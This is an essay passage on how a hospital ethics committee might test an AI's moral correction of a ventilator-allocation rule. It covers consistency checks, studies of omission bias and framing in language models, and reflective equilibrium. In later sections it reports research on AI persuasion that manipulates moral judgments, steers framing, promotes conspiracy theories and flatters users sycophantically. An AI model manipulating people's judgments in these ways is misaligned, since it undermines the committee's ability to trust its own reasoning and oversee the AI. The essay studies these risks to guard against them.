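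Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then get worse, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The bail case is the closest to the committee's problem because bail decisions have no ground truth, yet few people would defend a judge who counts an extra felony in the defendant's favor.

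### Four checks on the ventilator correction

Let A be the AI's claim that the rule wrongs disabled patients. The AI is "80% sure", so P(A) = 0.8. The committee should ask each further question in a separate conversation, so the AI cannot adjust later answers to match earlier ones.

The first check is that adding something to a claim cannot make it more likely:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

If the AI gives a probability of 0.85 to "the rule wrongs disabled patients and the hospital should use a lottery instead" but a lower probability to "the rule wrongs disabled patients", it has made a mistake, because the shorter claim is true whenever the longer one is.

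The probabilities of a claim and its denial must also add up to one:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.80 that the rule wrongs disabled patients and 0.35 that it does not, for a total of 1.15. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a classic argument for why this is an error, which it credits to Frank Ramsey. The argument treats probabilities as prices for bets. The AI would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the rule wrongs disabled patients, and 35 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. It would spend $1.15 on two tickets that are certain to pay exactly $1 in total. The two probabilities are incoherent even though nobody can settle a bet on whether a rule wrongs someone. This check requires the second question to be an exact denial of the first. "The rule is fair to everyone" would not work, because the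 rule could treat disabled patients fairly and wrong somebody else.

Preferences should be transitive:

if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z

Suppose the AI prefers a lottery to the life-expectancy rule, the life-expectancy rule to ten-year age bands, and age bands to a lottery. Whichever policy the hospital adopted, the AI would recommend replacing it.

Finally, a verdict V should stay the same when the description changes only in wording or in some morally irrelevant detail:

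V(x) = V(x′)

The committee should vary details that both sides consider irrelevant, such as the hospital's name or whether the rule is described by how many patients get a ventilator or how many do not. Deciding which details are irrelevant requires a moral judgment. Suppose the committee replaces a patient whose disability leaves him ten years to live with one whose heart disease does the same, and the AI's verdict changes. Supporters of the rule will call this inconsistent because they think only the ten years matter. But the double-jeopardy objection may give the AI a reason to treat the two patients differently, so the check would only repeat the original dispute.

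The committee can also check how the AI's confidence in the correction fits its confidence in the facts. Let C be the factual claim that the rule lowers disabled patients' chances of getting a ventilator. The law of total probability requires that

P(A) = P(A if C) × P(C) + P(A if not C) × P(not C)

Suppose the AI gives claim C a probability of 0.9, and gives the correction, A, a probability of 0.7 if C is true and 0.1 if C is false. It should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64% sure of the correction, not 80%. For larger sets of answers, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that states exactly when a set of probabilities is coherent. A computer can apply this test to all the answers at once, without an answer key.

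### How models score

The largest set of such checks on conceptual questions is ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. It contains close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all on probabilities or preference orderings. Models wrote the constraints and an automated process screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count toward the index. In August 2026 the best models were well below a perfect score, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach one. They regard a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people should not, by default, trust its reasoning on that set.

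Some evidence for this comes from questions with known answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obeyed the law of total probability, and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them. Models tended to be wrong on questions where their incoherence persisted. This incoherence was also question-specific, which suggests the committee should test the AI on questions about the ventilator rule and not rely on its general score.

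Models can also do well on single questions and badly on sets of related ones. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models on 493 sets of logically connected questions. The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. Each set has about four questions, and 0.83⁴ is about 0.47, so random mistakes could explain most of the inconsistency without any deep confusion.

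Models' preferences can also be inconsistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models with improved versions of the options they were comparing. Some models preferred A to B, and an improved A to the original A, yet preferred B to the improved A. The models were less coherent than earlier research had suggested, and reasoning before answering seemed to affect coherence more than model size did.

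### Verdicts that change with the wording

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people on realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. A further experiment used reworded dilemmas and 474 people. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often favored doing nothing. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, whereas people did not.

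404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A person who answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help has recommended both staying and leaving. Cheung and colleagues suspect that models' bias toward answering "no" comes from the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots.

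This matters to the committee because the AI's correction is advice not to adopt a rule. The AI might object because it is reluctant to act, not because of a view about disabled patients. To find out, the committee could ask whether to adopt the rule, then ask in another conversation whether to cancel the same rule, presented as due to take effect tomorrow. If the AI objects to the rule itself, it should answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

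Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built 218 pairs of dilemmas in this way. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend will kill it only if the driver says so, and in the other the friend will kill it unless the driver intervenes. Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas. They asked a model to answer each one as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist, and kept the dilemmas in which it consistently chose opposite outcomes under at least two of these roles. They then tested eight models without assigning them a role. The results for five of them were as follows.

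| Model | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Random answering would give the same outcome in half of the pairs, so the first three models did about as well as chance or slightly worse. Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones in the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it often made the opposite mistake of recommending action in both versions.

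Two remedies made omission bias worse on average: having the model argue against its first answer, and having it imagine the situation with the default reversed. Omission bias fell when the model reasoned step by step or stated a general moral principle before answering, though it also more often recommended acting both times. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer too early may use its later reasoning to defend that answer.

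Someone who sincerely believes that people should not interfere in what is already happening can answer "no" to both versions without making a mistake, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that acting is morally better than not acting. But the AI said that the rule wrongs disabled patients, and the rule would treat them the same way whether the committee adopted it today or let it take effect tomorrow.

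Other details also change verdicts. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* reports that GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when given survival figures, but in only 12% when given the equivalent death rates. In an insider-trading scenario from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in none of its runs with some company names and in 88.7% with others.

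The committee should compare such changes with how often the AI changes its mind for no reason. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum Am I The Asshole. Superficial rewording changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% range found when models judged the same text again. Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Most of the unstable verdicts were about morally ambiguous cases. Similarly, the dilemmas that Lee and colleagues selected for disagreement produced omission bias 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% for a random sample of their dilemmas. The committee should therefore expect the most inconsistency on contested questions like the ventilator rule.

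### Whether newer models still do this

Newer models answer more consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that framing effects and outwardly incompatible answers were substantially rarer in the most capable models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models on ten pairs of differently worded dilemmas. Every model gave the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, although with so few pairs the true rates could be about 20 percentage points lower. GPT-5.5 still changed its verdict in two of ten scenarios when people's demographic details changed, or in one of ten when it reasoned at length first. Xu, Zhu and Yan earlier tested nine models over 50,400 trials and found significant biases in all of them when dilemmas mentioned legally protected characteristics.

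The highest published rate of contradiction comes from weaker models. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three models related questions within one ethical theory, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction, but the largest model had only 20 billion parameters, so the figure is weak evidence about an AI that a hospital would consult in 2026.

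*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging whether an AI's replies broke certain rules were almost always more lenient when they checked a rule as part of a longer set than when they checked it alone. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply encouraging a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin broke a rule about regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violation when it checked a longer set that included it. An AI that checked the ventilator rule against the hospital's whole ethics code might therefore miss a problem that it would have found by checking one principle at a time.

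### Consistent and wrong

An AI can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong. A fanatic might be certain that disabled patients have no claim to a ventilator and apply this to every case. The fanatic's probabilities would add up, the preferences would be transitive, and the verdicts would not change with the wording. An AI that assigns a probability of 0.8 to a correction and 0.2 to its denial would be just as coherent if it swapped the two numbers.

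Some checks are also easy to pass without thinking. An AI that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies both P(A) ≥ P(A and B) and P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The committee could catch it by asking about "A and B" and "A and not B", whose probabilities must add up to P(A). The AI's answers would add up to 1 instead of 0.5.

Greater consistency could make a bad AI more dangerous. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, a November 2026 post by williawa, argues that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AIs safe. If developers fixed this weakness, an AI with bad aims might pursue them more coherently.

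Developers can also train for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* proposes de Finetti's condition as a training penalty as well as a test, and Liao and colleagues made a judge model more consistent by training it further. Such training may remove real errors, but it can also teach a model to make its other answers fit a mistake. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* describes a method that finds and repairs contradictions as a model answers. The method raised consistency by an average of 6.6 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8.

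A stable answer can also make a model look better informed than it is. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions unlike those in training, the models' confidence mostly tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, not how often they were right. An AI that gives the same verdict on the ventilator rule a hundred times may therefore be repeating a mistake.

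### Whether moral truths fit together

Defenders of consistency checks can reply that it is hard to stay consistent while being wrong about many things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described truth as a relatively simple web in which true things connect and lies do not fit. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives the example of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Their accounts match, but the story is likely to conflict eventually with something the detective knows to be true.

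An ethical version of this would test the AI's correction against more and more cases. If the AI says that it is always wrong to consider life expectancy, the committee can ask about a patient who will die tomorrow even with the ventilator and a patient who would live another 50 years with it. If the AI refuses to choose between them, it is consistent, but most people would take the refusal as a reason to doubt its principle. The intuition about the two patients then plays the same role as the detective's known fact, and consistency only connects the principle to that intuition.

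Queloz doubts that moral truths form such a web. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are several distinct values, that some inherently conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. If they are right, he argues, we should not expect truths about values to fit into one tidy system. Values have come from many traditions and may not reflect a single underlying order, whereas truths about geography fit together because they describe one planet.

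Suppose the AI says that the hospital ought to adopt the rule because it saves more years of life, and ought not to adopt it because of its effect on disabled patients. On Queloz's view, this conflict, unlike a contradiction about geography, need not show that anyone has made an error, and finding it need not make the committee less confident in either claim. The committee has to decide which value matters more here, and it may still regret overriding the other value or have a reason to compensate the patients who lose. If developers filtered out such conflicts, the AI might look more rational while giving a distorted picture of what is at stake.

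Utilitarians reply that there is only one fundamental value, and some Kantians reply that real duties never conflict, because a person can't have a duty to do the impossible. But a defender of consistency checks doesn't have to refute pluralism, because a pluralist AI can still be consistent. It can say without contradiction that the rule is good in one respect and bad in another, while giving coherent probabilities to the claim that the rule is wrong overall. Pluralism also doesn't explain why the AI's verdict should depend on a company's name or on the labels of the options.

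Pluralism causes more trouble for the transitivity check. Queloz discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. A lottery and the life-expectancy rule might be on a par. A slightly better lottery would beat the first one, but it might still be on a par with the rule. An AI that had to choose could then pick the first lottery over the rule, the better lottery over the first, and the rule over the better lottery. *Incoherent Values?* counts this pattern as intransitive, but here it would come from forcing the AI to choose when it had no preference. The committee should let the AI answer "neither is better".

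Queloz also argues that no AI can make the final judgment about what is important for the person who has to act. In one of his examples, someone is choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, and what matters to that person is clearly relevant. A hospital committee, however, decides for other people, who may reasonably want a better justification than what its members find important. They may also want similar patients to be treated alike, which gives the hospital a practical reason to be consistent even if moral truths conflict. Queloz (2025) himself argues in a companion paper that how systematic an AI's thinking needs to be depends on why people want it to be systematic.

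### How far a result should move the committee

Suppose the committee gave the correction a credence of 0.25 before it heard from the AI, and the AI's word doubled the odds from 1/3 to 2/3, which gives the committee its credence of 0.4. The committee then runs a set of checks that the AI would fail on 10% of its right corrections and 20% of its wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show why passing and failing the checks should change the committee's credence by different amounts.

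| Result | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails | 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The AI passes | 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 | 0.43 |

With these figures, failing a consistency check cancels all the support a correction gained from the AI proposing it, while passing adds almost none. A pass is weaker evidence when wrong corrections rarely fail, and training for consistency is likely to make failures even rarer.

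A failed check counts against the AI's reliability more than against the correction. If the AI would have objected to any rule that the committee called new, its objection is no evidence about this rule, and the committee should return its credence to 0.25, not zero. The double-jeopardy argument may still be good, and the committee can assess it without relying on the AI's word.

Further passes raise the odds less than a reader might infer from the table. If ten sets of checks were independent, passing all of them would multiply the odds by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2. But a coherent view that is wrong about disabled patients will tend to pass all ten for the same reason it passed the first.

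## Endorsement after reflection

Besides checking whether the AI's answers are consistent with each other, the committee can watch how its own members respond to a correction. If they endorse it after thinking hard about it, that may be evidence that the AI is right.

The test has two versions. In the actual version, a correction passes if the members accept it after weeks of reading and argument. In the ideal version, it passes if they would accept it under conditions such as knowing every relevant fact and making no errors in reasoning. The hospital can observe the first result but can only guess at the second. Many philosophers still care more about the ideal version, because real members may be tired or badly informed.

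### Reflective equilibrium and ideal observers

The term reflective equilibrium comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls proposed that people start from their considered judgments, the ones they make confidently, calmly and without a personal stake. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, they revise whichever seems less secure. Suppose a committee member believes that a ventilator should go to the patient who would gain the most years of life, but is sure that the hospital should not pass over a 30-year-old with cystic fibrosis for a healthy 30-year-old. She can give up the principle, apply it only when the difference in years is very large, or decide that her judgment about the patient came only from sympathy.

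Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that reflection is not enough if people only make their existing views consistent. To reach what he called wide reflective equilibrium, they must also consider rival principles and the background theories that support them, such as accounts of what a health system is for. The committee would therefore have to study the best arguments for and against the double-jeopardy objection.

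The ideal version goes back at least to Roderick Firth, who in 1952 analyzed moral claims in terms of an ideal observer. The observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines them all vividly, has no personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. On this view, the ventilator rule is wrong if such an observer would disapprove of it. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed full-information theories, which apply a similar idea to what is good for a particular person. On Railton's version, roughly, my good is what I would want my actual self to want if I were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. Two patients could then have different goods, so the committee would need another principle to decide between them.

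### Bad starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could find principles that fit this judgment, remove every conflict among his beliefs, and reach reflective equilibrium without making a mistake in the procedure. Similarly, if all the committee's members start out convinced that disabled people's lives are worth less, a month of careful thought might only make them more confident that the rule is fair.

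The best reply appeals to wide reflective equilibrium. Prejudice often rests on factual beliefs, such as the belief that people on long-term ventilation are miserable, and disabled patients can show the committee that these beliefs are false. Defenders can add that every method of inquiry has to start somewhere. Both points are reasonable, but a prejudice that does not depend on a false factual belief could still survive, and the committee would still need a reason to trust its initial judgments. Endorsement is therefore better evidence when it comes from people who started with different views. If members who had favored the rule and members who had opposed it all came to accept the correction, a single prejudice would not easily explain their agreement.

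### Why these conditions?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should care about ideal conditions in particular. We trust someone with good eyesight and a working watch to tell us the time because that person is more likely to get it right. A moral realist can defend calm and well-informed reflection in the same way. But someone who thinks ideal reflection makes a moral claim true cannot say that these conditions help people find the truth, because on that view there is no truth to find until the conditions are fixed. It then seems arbitrary to consult a calm and informed version of the committee instead of an angry one.

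David Sobel replied that information lets people respond to the thing itself instead of a mistaken picture of it. Someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin does not really want what is in the glass. Similarly, a member who supports the rule because he imagines that every patient with muscular dystrophy is unhappy is not responding to the actual patients. This is a good reason to require information, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring calm or impartiality.

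Sobel had also raised an earlier problem for full information. Some experiences rule out others, so nobody can know firsthand what both lifelong blindness and lifelong sight are like. There may be no point of view from which one person could compare all the lives at stake. The committee can partly get around this by listening to people who have lived each kind of life, though it must then decide how much weight to give their reports.

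Carlsmith, who was drawn to the view that people should value what their idealized selves would value, raises further doubts about it. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something no human can understand, and it thinks making happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith is not sure he should defer to it, even though it grew out of his own mind.

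Carlsmith also asks who chooses the ideal conditions. If people choose them by their present standards, they cannot be mistaken about those standards. If they use the standards they would have under ideal conditions, the account is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Requiring that people who go through a process approve of it does not help much, because someone who has been brainwashed may sincerely call it a moment of insight. He concludes that people still have to decide for themselves what to value, even if they appeal to idealized selves.

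Defenders can reply that many reasonable versions of the ideal may agree, and that some vagueness is harmless, since there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. The objection is also less serious for a committee that uses reflection only as evidence. Such a committee just needs better conditions than those in which it wrote the rule. But the brainwashing example still matters, because a committee that the AI had manipulated might endorse the correction wholeheartedly.

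### The order of reflection

Even without manipulation, people may reach different conclusions depending on what they read or experience first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers see two cases can influence which principles they later endorse. The order of longer experiences may matter too. A member who spends the first week with disabled patients may come to see the life tables as a threat to them, while one who starts with the life tables may see the same patients as hard cases for a sound policy.

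If this happens, the ideal version of the test may have no single answer. A defender can reply that differences caused by order may fade with longer reflection, and that where they don't, only conclusions common to most orders deserve authority. The committee can look for such conclusions by varying the order between groups, as with the expert panel. Suppose that 9 of 10 people accept the correction when they meet patients first, and 4 of 10 when they study the data first. The combined figure of 65% would hide that the result depends largely on the order. If 7 of 10 accepted it either way, the committee could at least rule out a large effect of order.

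### When the AI steers the reflection

An AI that corrects its principal will usually also explain the correction and answer questions about it, which can make people's endorsement weaker evidence that the correction is right. Suppose that people who reflect on an AI's corrections come to endorse 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a more persuasive AI raises these figures to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06. The table shows how each result would change the credence of a committee that starts at 0.4.

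| | Endorses right corrections | Endorses wrong corrections | Credence after endorsement | Credence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 80% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Skilled persuasion | 95% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The skilled persuader gets the committee to accept more of the corrections that are right, but the committee learns almost nothing about a correction from having accepted it. A rejection is still informative, because a correction that fails to convince people even with the persuader's help is more likely to be wrong.

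These figures are invented, but researchers have measured similar ones on questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question, while a partner tried to persuade them to choose one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.9. For human persuaders the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of about 2.4. Claude was more persuasive, so agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

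In this experiment people often resisted the wrong answer, perhaps because many of them already knew the right one. Participants had less protection in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), where each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and an AI argued for or against it. In that paper's first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so on average the AI was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

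Large changes of mind were better evidence of which side was true. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for one. A change of that size was 2.3 times as likely when the AI was arguing for what was usually the true side. Nobody has shown that something similar holds for moral questions, but if it does, a committee member completely abandoning the rule is better evidence for the correction than one only becoming less sure of it.

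Carlsmith points out a subtler difficulty. An AI may be able to predict that a person will give one answer if it explains a question one way and the opposite answer if it explains it another way. It can then influence the result without lying or even trying to persuade anyone. Suppose the committee's AI can accurately describe the ventilator rule either through the story of one young woman with muscular dystrophy who loses her bed, or through a table of the years of life the rule would save. If the members would reject the rule after the story and keep it after the table, the AI decides the outcome by choosing which one to start with. Asking the members which description they prefer doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would have to describe that choice in some way too.

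One test for manipulation is whether the same AI could also have convinced a similar committee that the rule is fair. If so, its success mostly shows how persuasive it is. But this test can miss manipulation that depends on its content and so works in only one direction. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists but could not turn egoists into altruists. An altruist may still see the novel as a kind of brainwashing, while its converts believe they have seen something true.

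### Experiments on moral advice

AI advice changes moral judgments, and people tend not to notice. In December 2022, ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers with a version of the trolley problem and asked for a judgment. They analyzed the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice they had received. In the case where saving the five requires pushing a man off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

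Afterward, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them may have been right, but Krügel and colleagues found that the judgments people said they would have made without advice still differed according to the advice they had read. Since the advice was randomly assigned, it must have caused the difference. Participants also thought they were less easily influenced than other people.

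A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that ChatGPT could influence people without giving any argument. A committee that accepts a correction may therefore be responding to the verdict, even if its members sincerely cite the AI's reasons. In two studies with 1,925 people, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. Some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were hard to shift.

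Newer experiments test whether people will accept moral views that they or most others reject. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI that gave reasons influenced them about as much as a human majority did. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults read an AI's arguments against their judgments on the trolley problem. About 32% reversed their judgment on turning the trolley, and 37% on pushing the man.

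If these effects are brief, the committee only has to wait for them to fade. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether they last, using two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, again a week later while discussing each one with a chatbot, and alone again two weeks after that.

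Lyu and colleagues wanted to separate two tendencies, objecting to harm as such and caring about total benefit. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does a lot of good overall, and in the other half it does not. Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is small, and R₂ the share when it is large. The standard formulas are

utilitarian inclination U = R₁ − R₂

rule-based inclination D = R₂ / (1 − U)

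A person can score high on both U and D. For example, someone who rejects 9 of 10 harmful acts with small benefits and 5 of 10 with large benefits has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued from. Right after the discussions, the group that had talked with the rule-based chatbot was 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and 0.98 lower on U. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

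A second study, with 274 Americans, provides evidence that doesn't depend on memory. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, including mandatory vaccination and assisted dying. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which lowered their agreement with 10 of the policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. The policies had little in common except that they were new, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more concerned with avoiding wrong than with doing good. An AI like the rule-based chatbot might persuade the ventilator committee to reject almost any new rule.

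Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, and that the changes lasted. They asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7 two weeks later, while the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

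Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could explain the change in ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the neutral condition does not, because its ratings started close to the middle. Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing. Krügel and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point, because Teng and colleagues did not ask participants directly.

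Most of these participants spent a few minutes on each dilemma, and many of the dilemmas were artificial. The committee would have a month to consider a rule it will have to apply, so its members might well be harder to influence. But they would also have much longer conversations with a much more capable AI.

### Asking which value is wiser

Researchers can ask people whether a change of values is an improvement, rather than whether they accept a conclusion. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a "moral graph" built this way. Participants first describe what they care about in a situation, and each value goes on a card. They then compare pairs of values and vote on whether a person who moved from one to the other became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow between the two values for that situation. A new value counts as wiser if it clarifies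 what was really important in the old one, or balances the old one with other important values.

In the ventilator case, someone might move from "save as many years of life as possible" to "save years of life, but don't let a disability count against a patient twice". If supporters of the original rule agreed that this person had become wiser, their votes would be stronger evidence for the correction than votes from people who had always opposed the rule. The method also lets people judge someone else's change of mind, which may be easier than admitting they need to change their own.

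However, participants vote after reading a language model's story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. The model is instructed to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so voters hear a case for the change before they vote on it. The model could probably write such a story for the reverse change too. The committee could test for this by giving half of the voters a story in which someone moves from the rule to the AI's view, and the other half a story in which someone moves from the AI's view to the rule. If 75% approve of the first change and 70% approve of the second, the votes mostly measure how well the model tells stories.

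Participants seem to have found the exercise worthwhile, since 70.3% agreed they had learned something about other people's values and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. These are good results for a method of bringing people together, but they don't show that the values with the most arrows are wiser.

### Regret in real conversations

If people often accepted bad moral advice from an AI, we might expect some of them to regret it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for cases in which people handed moral judgments over to Claude. They then looked for signs that any of these people later regretted it.

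Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of users handing over moral judgment to Claude. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, Claude gave a firm verdict, and the users rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues found no user in this sample who later regretted a value judgment, but they found regret about actions in about one in 5,600 conversations. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me".

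Finding no regretted value judgments is weak evidence that the judgments were good. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Suppose that 5% of people who accept a wrong correction do this, and nobody who accepts a right one does. Silence then favors the correction being right by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. People who have been misled may also never find out. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs about the world, such as conspiracy theories, kept believing them.

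Approval is no better as a guide. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave those with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that went against their own values, and these signs often included regret. A hospital that asked its members right after the discussion whether the AI had helped could therefore get an encouraging answer even if the correction was poor.

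### Making endorsement informative

The committee should not rely on warning its members that the AI could mislead them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behavior as justified. Some participants saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made them trust the chatbot slightly less, but it did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right. The effect of a warning could be different for the committee, whose AI disagrees with its principal.

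Delay is more useful if the members use the time. Lyu et al. and Teng et al. both found that much of an AI's influence remained after two weeks. So during the month, members should hear from disabled patients and intensive-care doctors, and consider cases that the AI did not choose.

They should also hear the opposing case from an advocate as skilled as the AI, perhaps another copy of it. Costello and colleagues found that when a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief in the conspiracy theories fell below its starting level. In one experiment, they also told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without this instruction, and still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. The hospital should give its AI the same instruction. But the story about the young woman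 who loses her bed could mislead the committee even if it were entirely true.

Some members should not talk to the AI. They could read a short, plain summary of the correction and discuss it among themselves while the others question the AI. If 70% of the first group and 75% of the second accepted the correction, the AI's skill in conversation would explain little of the result. If the figures were 20% and 75%, the committee should ask the second group what had convinced them and put those reasons to the first group in writing. Perhaps the AI gave the second group a good argument that was missing from the summary, in which case the argument should also persuade people who haven't talked to the AI.

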